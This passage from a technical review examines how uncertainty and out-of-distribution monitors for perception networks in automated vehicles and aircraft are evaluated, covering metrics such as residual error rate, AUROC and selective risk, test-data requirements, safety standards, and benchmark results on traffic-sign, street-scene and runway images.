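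PURSS has the strongest guarantee for a single decision, but it doesn't explain how to obtain a set that contains the true scene. A conformal method can supply such a set, as in the taxiing example, but its guarantee holds only with a certain probability and on familiar inputs. An OOD detector can indicate when these guarantees may no longer apply. The planner can then use a larger margin as a precaution, but no calibration data support its size. If the larger margin leaves no safe path, the car has to use its fallback.

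### Uncertainty maps for learned planners

Many recent driving systems plan with a neural network that is trained together with perception. Such a planner has no explicit safety distances that engineers could increase, so they give it the uncertainty as an additional input. *SUPER-AD* (2025) criticises earlier planners for ignoring perception uncertainty or representing it as ellipses, which are too rigid for the shapes in a real street. It combines each pixel's predicted class and uncertainty into an overhead map of how drivable each point is. Training also includes explicit rules about road structure and traffic norms, because caution about uncertain areas doesn't by itself keep a car in its lane.

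*Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a map of occupied and risky areas to an existing planner called GenAD. The average collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.40% to 0.26% under one evaluation protocol and from 0.17% to 0.08% under another. Part of this improvement came from handling uncertainty by giving less weight to unreliable information. That step reduced collisions from 0.36% to 0.33% under the first protocol and from 0.15% to 0.08% under the second, while the planned paths stayed almost as close to those of the human drivers. Other gains came from road-map data, which helped with static areas that the cameras couldn't see. Both protocols use recorded traffic, so a "collision" means that the planned path overlaps the recorded position of another road user, who cannot react to the car.

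## Which measurements show whether safety has improved?

The experiments described so far measure success by AUROC, F1 score, Brier score or the share of safe runs. These metrics track different things, and a monitor can improve on one without making the vehicle safer.

### Remaining errors and remaining accuracy

Henne and colleagues call a perception output certain if its confidence is above a monitor's fixed threshold and uncertain otherwise. Either kind can be correct or incorrect, which gives four groups. For example, if a network produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong, and the monitor rejects 700 wrong outputs and 900 correct ones, it accepts the remaining 300 wrong outputs and 8,100 correct ones.

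| | Certain (accepted) | Uncertain (rejected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Incorrect | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |

The accepted outputs give the RER and the RAR:

$$\mathrm{RER}=\frac{300}{10{,}000}=3\%,\qquad \mathrm{RAR}=\frac{8{,}100}{10{,}000}=81\%$$

Without the monitor, the system accepts every output, so the RER is 10% and the RAR is 90%. The monitor therefore reduces the RER by seven percentage points and the RAR by nine. Henne and colleagues plot the RAR against the RER for thresholds from 0 to 1, so an engineer can see how much accuracy would be lost in meeting a required RER.

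Research on *selective classification*, in which a classifier may decline to answer, uses a related pair of numbers, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines compactly. *Coverage* is the share of outputs that the monitor accepts, here 84%. *Selective risk* is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, here 300 out of 8,400, or 3.6%. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives a *risk-coverage curve*. The two pairs contain the same information, because

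$$\mathrm{RER}=\text{risk}\times\text{coverage},\qquad \mathrm{RAR}=(1-\text{risk})\times\text{coverage}.$$

Selective risk and RER can still rank two monitors differently. Suppose a second monitor rejects 800 of the wrong outputs and 4,200 of the right ones. It accepts the remaining 5,000 outputs, and 200 of them are wrong. Its RER is only 2%, but its selective risk is 4%, higher than the first monitor's 3.6%. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, explain when to use each. Selective risk is the chance that an accepted output is wrong, so it suits a planner about to act on one. The RER, which they call "generalized risk", is the chance that an output the monitor hasn't checked yet will be both wrong and accepted, so it suits an engineer who wants to know how often errors get through.

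### What AUROC and calibration error leave out

In error detection, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It requires no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing signals, but it doesn't depend on how often the network is wrong. The monitor in the example catches 70% of errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs. At those rates, the RER would be 0.3% for a network that is wrong on 1% of outputs and 9% for one that is wrong on 30%, although the AUROC could be identical.

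The AUROC can even rise while more errors get past the monitor. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) that some signals require changes to the network's training, which change the errors that the monitor has to find. Suppose a network makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs and the monitor catches 300 of them. A new training method causes another 500 errors, most of them easy to detect, and the monitor catches 450 of these. It now catches 75% of all errors instead of 60%, so its AUROC improves if false alarms stay equally rare. But the monitor misses 250 errors instead of 200, so the RER rises from 2% to 2.5%.

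Jaeger and colleagues found a similar conflict in practice. ConfidNet, a second network trained to estimate the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, which outweighed its weaker error detection and gave it a lower selective risk averaged over all coverage levels.

A formula shows how the two effects combine. Let $a$ be the network's accuracy and $A$ the AUROC for its errors. The average RER over all coverage levels is

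$$\overline{\mathrm{RER}}=a(1-a)(1-A)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2 .$$

The average RER is the probability that a randomly chosen output is wrong and still passes when the threshold is the confidence of another randomly chosen output. If the threshold comes from a correct output, a wrong output passes with probability $1-A$, where $A$ is the AUROC. If it comes from a wrong output, another wrong output passes half of the time. A network with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 90% therefore has an average RER of 1.4%, while one with 98% accuracy and an AUROC of only 70% has an average RER of 0.6%.

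A model with a slightly higher AUROC may not leave fewer errors in the outputs that a system keeps. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, compared two models that predict which segments of a street scene are false detections. One, a version of meta-classification, had the slightly higher AUROC, 84.2% against 83.8%. But when the system kept 90% of the segments in each image, 24.7% of those kept were false, against 24.5% with the other model. Part of this reversal may come from the weighting, because the AUROC counts every segment equally and the share of false segments counts every image equally.

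The RER can be high even when the calibration error is zero. If a network is right 90% of the time and gives every output a confidence of 90%, a monitor can only accept everything, with an RER of 10%, or reject everything. Conversely, a signal can rank outputs well, and so have a good risk-coverage curve, but still be poorly calibrated. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark of aerial images, notes that a network can give a correct pixel a probability of 0.99 or 0.55 without changing the curve, as long as the pixels' ranking stays the same.

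Whether calibration matters depends on how the vehicle uses the signal. Jaeger and colleagues argue that a monitor needs only a good ranking if engineers choose its threshold from labelled data, for instance so that at most 5% of accepted outputs are wrong. A vehicle that compares an error probability with the drawbacks of a fallback, or calculates a collision risk from it, also needs calibration. When Jaeger and colleagues tested thresholds chosen from data, the risk stayed within the chosen limit on new images of the same kind but began to exceed it as they corrupted the images more strongly.

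Numerical precision can also distort the comparison. In the same study, a large classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was so confident that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded about 82% of its top softmax scores to exactly 1, so those scores could no longer be ranked against each other. The AUROC was 85.9% with this rounding and 94.9% with 64-bit arithmetic. A new method may therefore seem to outperform the softmax score only because rounding lowered the softmax score's AUROC.

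### Four research fields with different tests

Jaeger and colleagues object that separate research fields all promise to detect a classifier's failures but test their signals on incompatible tasks.

| Field | Aim of the signal | Usual measure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | Rank right outputs above wrong ones | AUROC for errors | Ignores the network's accuracy |
| OOD detection | Separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones | AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | Ignores whether outputs are right |
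| Selective classification | Reduce errors among accepted outputs | Selective risk at a given coverage | Rarely tests changed conditions |
| Uncertainty quantification | Produce meaningful probabilities | Brier score or log-likelihood | Mixes ranking with calibration |

A detector's score can depend heavily on whether its task is to detect OOD images or errors. Suppose a test set contains 900 clear images, of which the network misreads 90, and 100 foggy ones, of which it misreads 40. A perfect OOD detector rejects exactly the foggy images and gets an AUROC of 100% on OOD detection. Yet it misses 90 of the 130 errors and rejects 60 correct outputs, so the RER falls only from 13% to 9%, and the RAR falls from 87% to 81%. A perfect error detector would reduce the RER to zero without false alarms. On the OOD task, however, it would be scored as missing 60% of the foggy images and raising false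 alarms on 10% of the clear ones.

Jaeger and colleagues therefore propose comparing all these methods by how well they detect the classifier's actual errors, on familiar images as well as on corrupted ones, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. In their comparison, no method from the literature beat the softmax score across the whole range. The common OOD methods did best only on images from a completely different context, such as house numbers shown to an animal classifier.

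A planner can still use OOD scores as a warning that its margins and probabilities may no longer be valid. But a monitor's success at detecting unfamiliar images is weak evidence of how many wrong outputs it removes.

They recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve as the common measure. It averages selective risk over all coverage levels. Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger, later found a flaw in it. Selective risk divides by the number of accepted outputs, so a single confident error dominates it at low coverage. Among 100 outputs ranked by confidence, an error in the top-ranked output counts about seven times as much as one in the middle. They replaced selective risk with generalized risk, which makes the area equal the average RER in the formula above and reduces that ratio to about two. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores, the new measure substantially changed the ranking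 of methods on five of six datasets.

An average over all thresholds helps researchers compare methods, but a vehicle operates at only one or a few. The average includes settings that no engineer would choose, such as rejecting 95% of outputs. For a particular vehicle, the RER and RAR at the thresholds it uses are more informative.

### Comparing a system with and without its monitor

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, assess the network and its monitor, which they call a supervisor, as one system. They calculate the network's accuracy only on accepted outputs, because the system doesn't use the others, and report it together with the acceptance rate. In the worked example, this *supervised accuracy* $a_s$ is 96.4% and the acceptance rate $\Delta$ is 84%. The *S-score* combines the two:

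$$S_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,a_s\,\Delta}{\beta^2a_s+\Delta}$$

With $\beta=1$, accuracy and the share of outputs accepted count equally, and the system in the example scores 89.8% with the monitor. Without the monitor, it accepts every output with an accuracy of 90% and scores 94.7%. The monitor removes 70% of the errors but lowers the score because the system accepts fewer outputs. With $\beta=0.5$, which gives accuracy more weight, the score is 93.7% with the monitor and 91.8% without it. Engineers should therefore choose $\beta$ based on how serious errors are compared with fallbacks before they compare monitors.

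Weiss and Tonella also argue against choosing the threshold by maximising a score such as F1 on known errors, because developers can't assume that those errors represent the ones that occur in operation. They instead set an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 1%, 5% or 10%, and derive the threshold from outputs known to be correct. This controls how often the vehicle stops unnecessarily, but it doesn't limit the RER, which developers still have to measure separately.

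Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that can take into account what the vehicle does after an alarm. They assign two numbers to each input $x_i$: a safety return $R^S$, which is high if the situation stays safe, and a mission return $R^M$, which is high if the vehicle makes progress. They then compare the network alone, $f$, with the network and its monitor, $(f,m)$, and with a perfect network, $f^*$:

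$$\text{Safety gain}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i)-R^S_f(x_i)\bigr)$$

$$\text{Residual hazard}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(R^S_{f^*}(x_i)-R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i)\bigr)$$

$$\text{Availability cost}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(R^M_f(x_i)-R^M_{(f,m)}(x_i)\bigr)$$

In the simplest version, the safety return is 0 when the monitor accepts a wrong output and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 when the monitor rejects a correct output and 1 otherwise. In the worked example, the safety gain is 7%, the residual hazard is 3% and the availability cost is 9%. The residual hazard equals the RER, and adding it to the safety gain gives the network's original error rate of 10%.

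These values depend on what the experimenters count as an error. In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues count a whole image as wrong if the detector misses the runway or reports one that isn't there. They accept a detection only if its IoU with the true runway is at least 0.7, whereas most applications use 0.5. A stricter threshold reclassifies some correct outputs as errors, which can change all three measures even though the network and the monitor stay the same.

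The measures can also show that a monitor does harm. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a drone that has to make an emergency landing. If the monitor rejects every landing place, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. Rejecting a good landing place can therefore make the outcome worse, so the safety gain can be negative. A count of detected errors doesn't include this risk.

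### Errors with different consequences

A simple measurement treats all errors alike. Guerin and colleagues point out that reading a 30 km/h sign as 20 km/h is less serious than reading a stop sign as a 30 km/h sign, and that missing a pedestrian on the pavement may not create a hazard. Aravantinos and Schlicht propose dividing errors much more finely than "missed object" or "wrong class". Their examples include a missed pedestrian, a missed bicycle, a car mistaken for a pedestrian, and a heading that is wrong by less than 5 or 10 degrees.

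One way to include these differences is to give every missed error a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{RER}_w=\frac1N\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{missed errors}}w_i$$

Suppose one monitor lets 300 errors through, 30 of which involve a pedestrian in the car's path. Another lets 400 through, but only 10 involve such a pedestrian. If the pedestrian errors have a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0.01, the weighted RER is 0.33% for the first monitor and 0.14% for the second. The second monitor would be the safer choice, although its unweighted RER is higher (4% against 3%).

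The weight of a perception error also depends on distance and the planned path. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 30 metres to stop. If perception misses a pedestrian at 25 metres, it may be too late to correct the error. At 100 metres, the network has several more seconds of images in which to detect the pedestrian. Missing an object beside the road matters less if the car will drive straight on than if it is about to turn towards it.

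Choosing weights requires a judgement about harm, and a developer could choose weights that favour a particular monitor. It is safer to fix the weights before the test and also report the unweighted number of missed errors for each object type and distance.

### From frames to accidents

Even a weighted RER isn't an accident rate. At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, a car processes 720 frames per kilometre, so an RER of 0.1% per frame would mean about 0.7 missed errors per kilometre, most of which would have no consequences. The danger depends on how the errors are distributed, which the RER doesn't measure. Twenty missed errors could be single frames from encounters with 20 different pedestrians, each corrected a tenth of a second later, or two seconds in which the car doesn't detect one pedestrian.

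A simple model of the accident rate multiplies three factors:

$$\text{collisions per km}=E\times m\times c$$

Here $E$ is the number of critical encounters (such as a pedestrian stepping into the road) per kilometre, $m$ is the share of these encounters in which an undetected error lasts too long, and $c$ is the share of such failures that end in a collision. If there is one encounter every 100 km, perception fails for too long in one of 1,000 encounters, and one in ten of these failures leads to a collision, the car has one such collision per million kilometres. A better monitor reduces $m$. The frame-level RER helps to estimate $m$ only if engineers also know how long errors last.

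This model leaves out accidents that the fallback causes. If the car makes one unnecessary stop per 1,000 km, and one in 10,000 of these stops leads to a rear-end collision, the fallback adds one collision per 10 million km.

Weiss and Tonella note that researchers nearly always evaluate monitors on the network's outputs, although monitors are meant to prevent failures of the whole system. The two kinds of evaluation can give very different results. In a simulated braking test by Guerin and colleagues, the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard when measured frame by frame, but prevented only half of the accidents. The loss of availability was 6.5% measured by wrongly rejected frames and 80% measured by lost driving time, because a single emergency stop ended the drive.

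### How much test data a claim needs

A test without any missed errors doesn't show that the RER is zero. If the true RER is 0.1%, the probability that $n$ independent inputs contain no missed error is $0.999^n$. This falls to 5% at

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995 .$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the RER is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 independent inputs with no missed errors. The test needs about 4,700 inputs if there is one missed error, and about 10,500 if there are five. The required number is inversely proportional to the limit, so showing an RER below 0.001% requires about 300,000 inputs with no missed errors.

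Independent inputs are hard to collect. A camera that records ten frames per second produces 3,000 frames in five minutes, but if the car follows the same lorry all that time, the frames amount to little more than one test. The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. To support the same limit separately for each of 20 combinations of weather, light and road type, developers need about 60,000 independent inputs in total.

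Claims about accidents require even more evidence. Suppose the target is at most one collision per 100 million kilometres. If the car meets one critical encounter every 100 km and one in ten perception failures causes a collision, perception may fail in no more than one of 100,000 encounters. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure, or 30 million kilometres of driving. Simulation can produce encounters faster, but developers must then show that the simulated errors resemble real ones.

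Developers can measure a monitor's detection rate only on inputs that the network gets wrong. In the worked example, the monitor caught 700 of 1,000 errors, so the true rate is probably between 67% and 73%. If the network were wrong on only 0.1% of inputs, developers would need about a million labelled inputs to collect 1,000 errors. They can produce errors faster by corrupting images, but the monitor may catch these errors more or less often than those that occur naturally.

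Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* describes a way to include doubts about measured performance in a safety argument. In its example, a classifier recognises 470 of 480 construction signs, or about 98%. Because the sample is small, a cautious estimate is 96%. Including uncertainty about the classifier's calibration lowers the estimate to about 95%. The method can also include doubts about the quality of the data and the description of the environment, which may be larger but are harder to quantify.

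### What safety standards ask developers to show

Safety engineers start from the harm a whole vehicle could cause, so they cannot judge an RER on its own. Aravantinos and Schlicht describe the procedure in ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in cars. Engineers identify the vehicle's hazards, set safety goals and assign each goal an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigour. They know which errors of a neural network matter, and how rare these must be, only after deriving requirements for individual components from these goals.

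Aravantinos and Schlicht classify uncertainty estimation as a *safety mechanism*, which detects faults during operation and limits their consequences. To use one, engineers must list the possible faults, find a way to detect each, define the reaction, and measure the *diagnostic coverage*, the share of faults that the mechanism detects. In the worked example, coverage is 70% if every wrong output counts as a fault. For this purpose, an uncertainty estimate only has to cross a threshold when a fault occurs, which developers can test with ordinary labels. It doesn't have to be a realistic probability, which is hard to verify because no one can label the "true" uncertainty of an image.

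Engineers normally use such mechanisms for random hardware faults, whereas software fails systematically, meaning that the same input always produces the same error. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that neural networks nevertheless resemble hardware, because shifting a pedestrian slightly in the image can change the result unpredictably. The analogy supports measuring failure rates, but engineers can't assume that a network's errors are independent, because low sun may cause the same error in every car of a fleet at once.

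ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers cases where a network works as designed but still gives a wrong label, which isn't a malfunction in the usual sense. Developers must show that the remaining risk from the system's limitations is acceptable, both in known hazardous scenarios and in those not yet discovered. RER measurements in rain or darkness can support the case for known scenarios. Covering undiscovered ones requires evidence from broad testing and from operation, where an OOD detector can help find them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers set safety requirements for the AI system, use suitable data, and show with evidence that the system meets those requirements. Neither document sets a general limit for the RER, so developers have to justify their own.

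Dario and colleagues explain that EASA, the European aviation regulator, applies the operational design domain (ODD) to the machine-learning component itself. Developers specify an ODD for that component and should collect training data that represent it. This reveals gaps that an average error rate would hide, such as the 36% of runway images that lay outside the specified approach cone.

Safety still needs to be measured after a system is approved and deployed, because conditions change. Hodge and colleagues argue that a system must keep checking that it meets its safety requirements in operation and record any violation that would invalidate the safety case. For a perception monitor, one such violation would be an RER above the limit the developers justified. Vehicles can't measure the RER directly on the road because no one labels the images there, so developers have to estimate it from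 later frames, other sensors or samples that people label afterwards.

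## How many wrong perception decisions do the signals remove on recorded images?

On recorded images with known labels, experimenters can count how many wrong outputs and how many correct outputs a monitor rejects. Both counts matter because a monitor that rejected 30% of outputs at random would remove 30% of the errors but also 30% of the correct outputs, leaving the error rate among accepted outputs unchanged. A signal is useful only if it removes a larger share of the errors than of the correct outputs.

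### Digits, small photographs and traffic signs

The early evidence comes from a 2020 benchmark in which Henne and colleagues compared the softmax score with Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, learned confidence and evidential networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs in 43 classes (GTSRB). The ensemble had seven members, and the dropout method used 100 passes.

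The deep ensemble gave the best results on all three collections. On CIFAR-10, it could cut the RER (wrong but accepted) from almost 12% to 2% if engineers tolerated a drop in the RAR (right and accepted) from about 88% to 75%. The monitor would then remove about 83% of the errors and 15% of the correct outputs, which is far better than random rejection. Even so, a vehicle with this monitor would use its fallback on 23% of images, and more than half of those rejections would be false alarms.

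If the network were wrong on only 1% of images, a monitor with the same two rates would reject about 18 correct outputs for every error.

On MNIST, the RER fell from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with only a slight loss of RAR. Monte Carlo dropout could reduce the RER further, but the RAR would fall by almost four percentage points, a loss of more than ten correct outputs for every error removed. Henne and colleagues advise caution with these results because the methods often differ by only a few images. An error rate of 0.3% is 30 errors on the standard test set of 10,000 digits.

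Of the three tasks, traffic sign recognition is the closest to driving. At low thresholds, the monitors removed errors while rejecting few correct outputs. Learned confidence, dropout and the softmax score performed similarly, but the other methods could reduce the RER further than softmax. The highest threshold tested was 0.995, so any error with a softmax score above that was never rejected.

Henne and colleagues had not expected softmax to do so well, and they attribute its performance to the small size of their network. Most of their results come from a six-layer network, and Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the confidence of small networks tends to match their accuracy. To check this explanation, Henne and colleagues compared the six-layer network with the deeper VGG16 on CIFAR-10. VGG16's softmax scores were much less useful for reducing the RER and significantly worse calibrated.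 The good result for traffic signs may therefore not carry over to the larger networks that many vehicles use.

Network size affected the other signals too. With VGG16, the dropout passes gave almost identical outputs, so their spread contained hardly any information. The team suspects that such a large network learns many redundant paths to the same answer, so switching off some of them changes little. But learned confidence worked considerably better with VGG16, so the team used VGG16 for learned confidence and the six-layer network for the other methods. Some of the difference between learned confidence and the other methods may therefore be due to the choice of network.

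The benchmark has no results for evidential networks on traffic signs because they did not perform reasonably well with either network. In their 2021 white paper, Henne and colleagues explain that training had been unstable and that they solved the problem in a later benchmark. The missing results are therefore not evidence that evidential networks are unsuited to traffic signs.

A threshold that works for one signal may be useless for another. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble, dropout and softmax never gave a confidence below 0.3, even to wrong outputs, and separated errors from correct outputs best at a threshold of around 0.8. Learned confidence and evidential networks gave very low confidence to most errors, but also to some correct outputs, so even a low threshold caused false alarms. These two methods gave engineers a much wider range of thresholds to choose from. The team suggested combining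 the ensemble, which was well calibrated, with learned confidence, which was good at rejecting errors.

All these trade-offs come from curves drawn on the test images. On the road, engineers have to fix the threshold in advance, so the actual RER and RAR may differ from those in the benchmark. Fraunhofer IKS's *How to teach AI to question itself* adds that how the methods compare depends on the network architecture and on shifts between training and test data, so no method is best for every use.

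The ensemble's main drawback is that the car has to run several networks on every image. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) proposes running only one member on each video frame, a different one each time, and combining their outputs for the same tracked traffic sign. This takes as much computation as a single network, though the car still has to store all the members. In tests on sequences of traffic signs, the method was competitive with a full ensemble in accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty estimates, and it outperformed single networks and Monte Carlo dropout. It needs several frames of the same sign, so it cannot help on the first frame.

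### The cost of rejecting unfamiliar classes

In the 2020 benchmark, every test image belonged to a class the network had learned. *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2020) added images of classes the network had not learned. Every such image that the monitor accepts counts towards the RER, so if they make up half of the test images, the RER without a monitor is at least 50%.

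Schwaiger and colleagues trained three network architectures on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and aerial scenes. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, Belgian traffic signs and a different split of the aerial scenes. The deep ensemble again did best, closely followed by evidential networks. The monitors could reject some of the unfamiliar images with a reasonable loss of accuracy, but no method could reject a significant portion without greatly reducing overall performance. Schwaiger and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates alone are not enough for reliable OOD detection.

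*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) measured this drawback for three other signals: the softmax score, ODIN and OpenMax. ODIN alters the image slightly in a way that affects the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. OpenMax uses distances from the training data to estimate the probability that an image belongs to an unknown class.

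The team trained four networks on CIFAR-10 and mixed the test images with unfamiliar ones: photographs from Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), house numbers, or random noise. The table shows the percentage of familiar images that a monitor rejects when its threshold is strict enough to reject 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The ranges cover the three signals.

| Network | Other photographs | House numbers | Random noise |
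|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 56 to 67 | 10 to 13 | 3 to 10 |
| VGG16 | 60 to 72 | 31 to 67 | 98 to 100 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 46 to 52 | 27 to 43 | 1 to 8 |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | 58 to 71 | 28 to 49 | 20 to 27 |

Even in the best case for other photographs, the monitor rejects 46% of the familiar images. If one image in 100 on the road showed an unfamiliar class, then out of 10,000 images the monitor would reject 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and about 4,600 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Engineers could reduce these false alarms by accepting a lower detection rate, but the monitor would then miss more unfamiliar objects.

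With VGG16, ODIN and OpenMax did worse than guessing at telling random noise from real photographs. Their AUROC was only about 6%, which means they nearly always scored the noise as more familiar than the photographs. With DenseNet-121, their AUROC was about 95%. Developers therefore cannot assume that a monitor tested on one network will work on another, even one trained on the same images.

Which signal did best also depended on the measure. On the other photographs, ODIN had the highest AUROC with all four networks, but at the 95% detection rate softmax rejected fewer familiar images with three of them. The team tuned the methods only once rather than separately for each network, so better tuning might improve some results. The monitors also improved almost in proportion to the network's accuracy during training.

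### Segmentation of street scenes

The proposal in the 2021 white paper concerns object detection in traffic, but its published measurements cover only image classification. Henne and colleagues used classification to find promising methods, then chose to adapt deep ensembles to object detection. Unlike a classifier, an object detector can miss an object entirely, report one that is not there or draw its box in the wrong place. The RER of 2% on CIFAR-10 therefore does not predict how many wrong detections a car's monitor would accept.

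Segmentation is closer to driving because the network must label a whole street scene. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes mostly from German cities. Their monitor uses the network's output scores to compute a Mahalanobis distance for every pixel, and rejects pixels too far from correctly labelled training pixels of the predicted class.

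The team measured risk as 1 minus the IoU of the accepted pixels, so it includes both missed and false regions. This risk differs from the RER because the IoU ignores pixels that neither the network nor the true label assigns to the class. Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% with at least half of the pixels accepted. The table gives the results for a 101-layer DeepLab network, which performed best outside Cityscapes.

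| Test images | Risk without monitor | Pixels accepted at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 19% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 (Karlsruhe) | 25% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 (southern Germany) | 31% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 43% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 43% | 0.1% |

The monitor worked well where the network already worked well. On the American and Israeli images, it had to reject more than 99% of the pixels to meet the risk limit. Keeping half of the pixels would have left a risk of about 29%. On A2D2, a dataset from the carmaker Audi, the network narrowly missed the requirement, with a risk of 15.24% with half of the pixels kept. The monitor roughly halved the risk there, but the car would have had no accepted label for half of the image.

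These differences come from more than location. Some BDD100K cameras don't face straight ahead, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, so a network can lose points for a label that would have been right under the Cityscapes rules. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair and suggest retraining the networks on several datasets.

Another of the networks, PSPNet, was the most accurate on Cityscapes, but its IoU on the American images of BDD100K was 47%, against 57% for the DeepLab network. On several collections, a stricter threshold increased PSPNet's risk because the monitor removed correct pixels instead of wrong ones. Engineers who chose a network by its Cityscapes results would have picked PSPNet, which coped less well with new places than the DeepLab network.

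The results are also better than a car could achieve with this monitor, because the team varied the threshold separately for each image, between the smallest and largest distances in that image. They note that this is not feasible in operation. Pixel coverage also doesn't show which objects the monitor accepts. Road, buildings and sky fill most of a street scene, so a monitor could accept 90% of the pixels and still reject every pixel of a distant pedestrian.

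Segmentation networks have improved since then, and many now build on *foundation models*, large networks trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to a task. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) write that these models have unprecedented accuracy and perform better across domains, but are prone to overconfidence and sensitive to changed conditions in the real world. The improved networks therefore still need a monitor.

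### Object detectors in simulated traffic

SMIRK, an openly released driver-assistance system that brakes for pedestrians, shows how an OOD monitor can fit into a safety case. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) describes how Henriksson and his colleagues, led by Markus Borg, developed SMIRK. Its monitor, which they call a supervisor, uses the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder.

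SMIRK needed such an additional measure because standard techniques for car software often don't suit neural networks. Henriksson estimates that, at the strictest safety level of ISO 26262, about two thirds of the recommended techniques for reducing software risk don't apply to machine learning or need adapting. The SMIRK team followed AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments for machine learning in autonomous systems.

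SMIRK is evidence that developers can trace a supervisor from a safety requirement to an implementation. It is weaker evidence about how many errors a supervisor removes on the road, because its dataset comes from a driving simulator, where pedestrians and lighting may be easier or harder for the detector than in reality.

Chen and Wang (2025) tested a monitor for a more general object detector in *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology carried out with Volvo Cars. They used images from the driving simulator CARLA and trained the detector, a small version of YOLOv5, on scenes from one simulated town. The monitor measures the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between an image's features and the centre of the training data. It shares the detector's feature-extracting layers, so the detector can reuse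 the features of every image that the monitor accepts.

The distance was about 180 to 200 for images from the training town, 220 to 260 for images from other simulated towns, and 260 to 280 for unrelated images, such as photographs of animals. When Chen and Wang added increasing amounts of noise to the street scenes, the distance rose and the detector's IoU fell. They suggested a threshold of about 240, which would reject the unrelated images but also some images from the other towns, whether or not the detector's output was correct.

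The monitor was tested on noisy images with distances between 235 and 245, a range in which familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. Removing the images it flagged raised the mean IoU from 0.028 to 0.035, a relative gain of 24.6%. A perfect match has an IoU of 1, so both values mean that the detector found almost nothing. The monitor therefore still accepted images on which the detector had failed, and a lower threshold would have been safer for this kind of noise.

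The more useful result is that IoU fell as the distance grew, which suggests that the distance can indicate declining performance before detection fails completely. But Chen and Wang created the decline with artificial noise and did not test the monitor in real traffic. The mean IoU also doesn't measure how many errors the monitor removed or how many correct detections it rejected.

### Three monitors for runway images

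The 2026 runway study by Dario and colleagues reports both numbers for a very small version of YOLOv5 and its three monitors. The monitors check the aircraft's position and attitude (ODD), the image (OOD) and the detector's internal features (wrong-output). The team tested the detector and monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen in training.

Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The table shows the share of errors and the share of correct outputs that each combination rejected, calculated from the team's results. The last column shows how often the accepted outputs were wrong.

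| Monitors | Errors removed | Correct outputs lost | RER | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Wrong-output | 20% | 8% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 37% | 34% | 12.7% | 19.5% |
| ODD and wrong-output | 37% | 25% | 12.7% | 17.6% |
| OOD and wrong-output | 35% | 25% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
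| All three | 48% | 39% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

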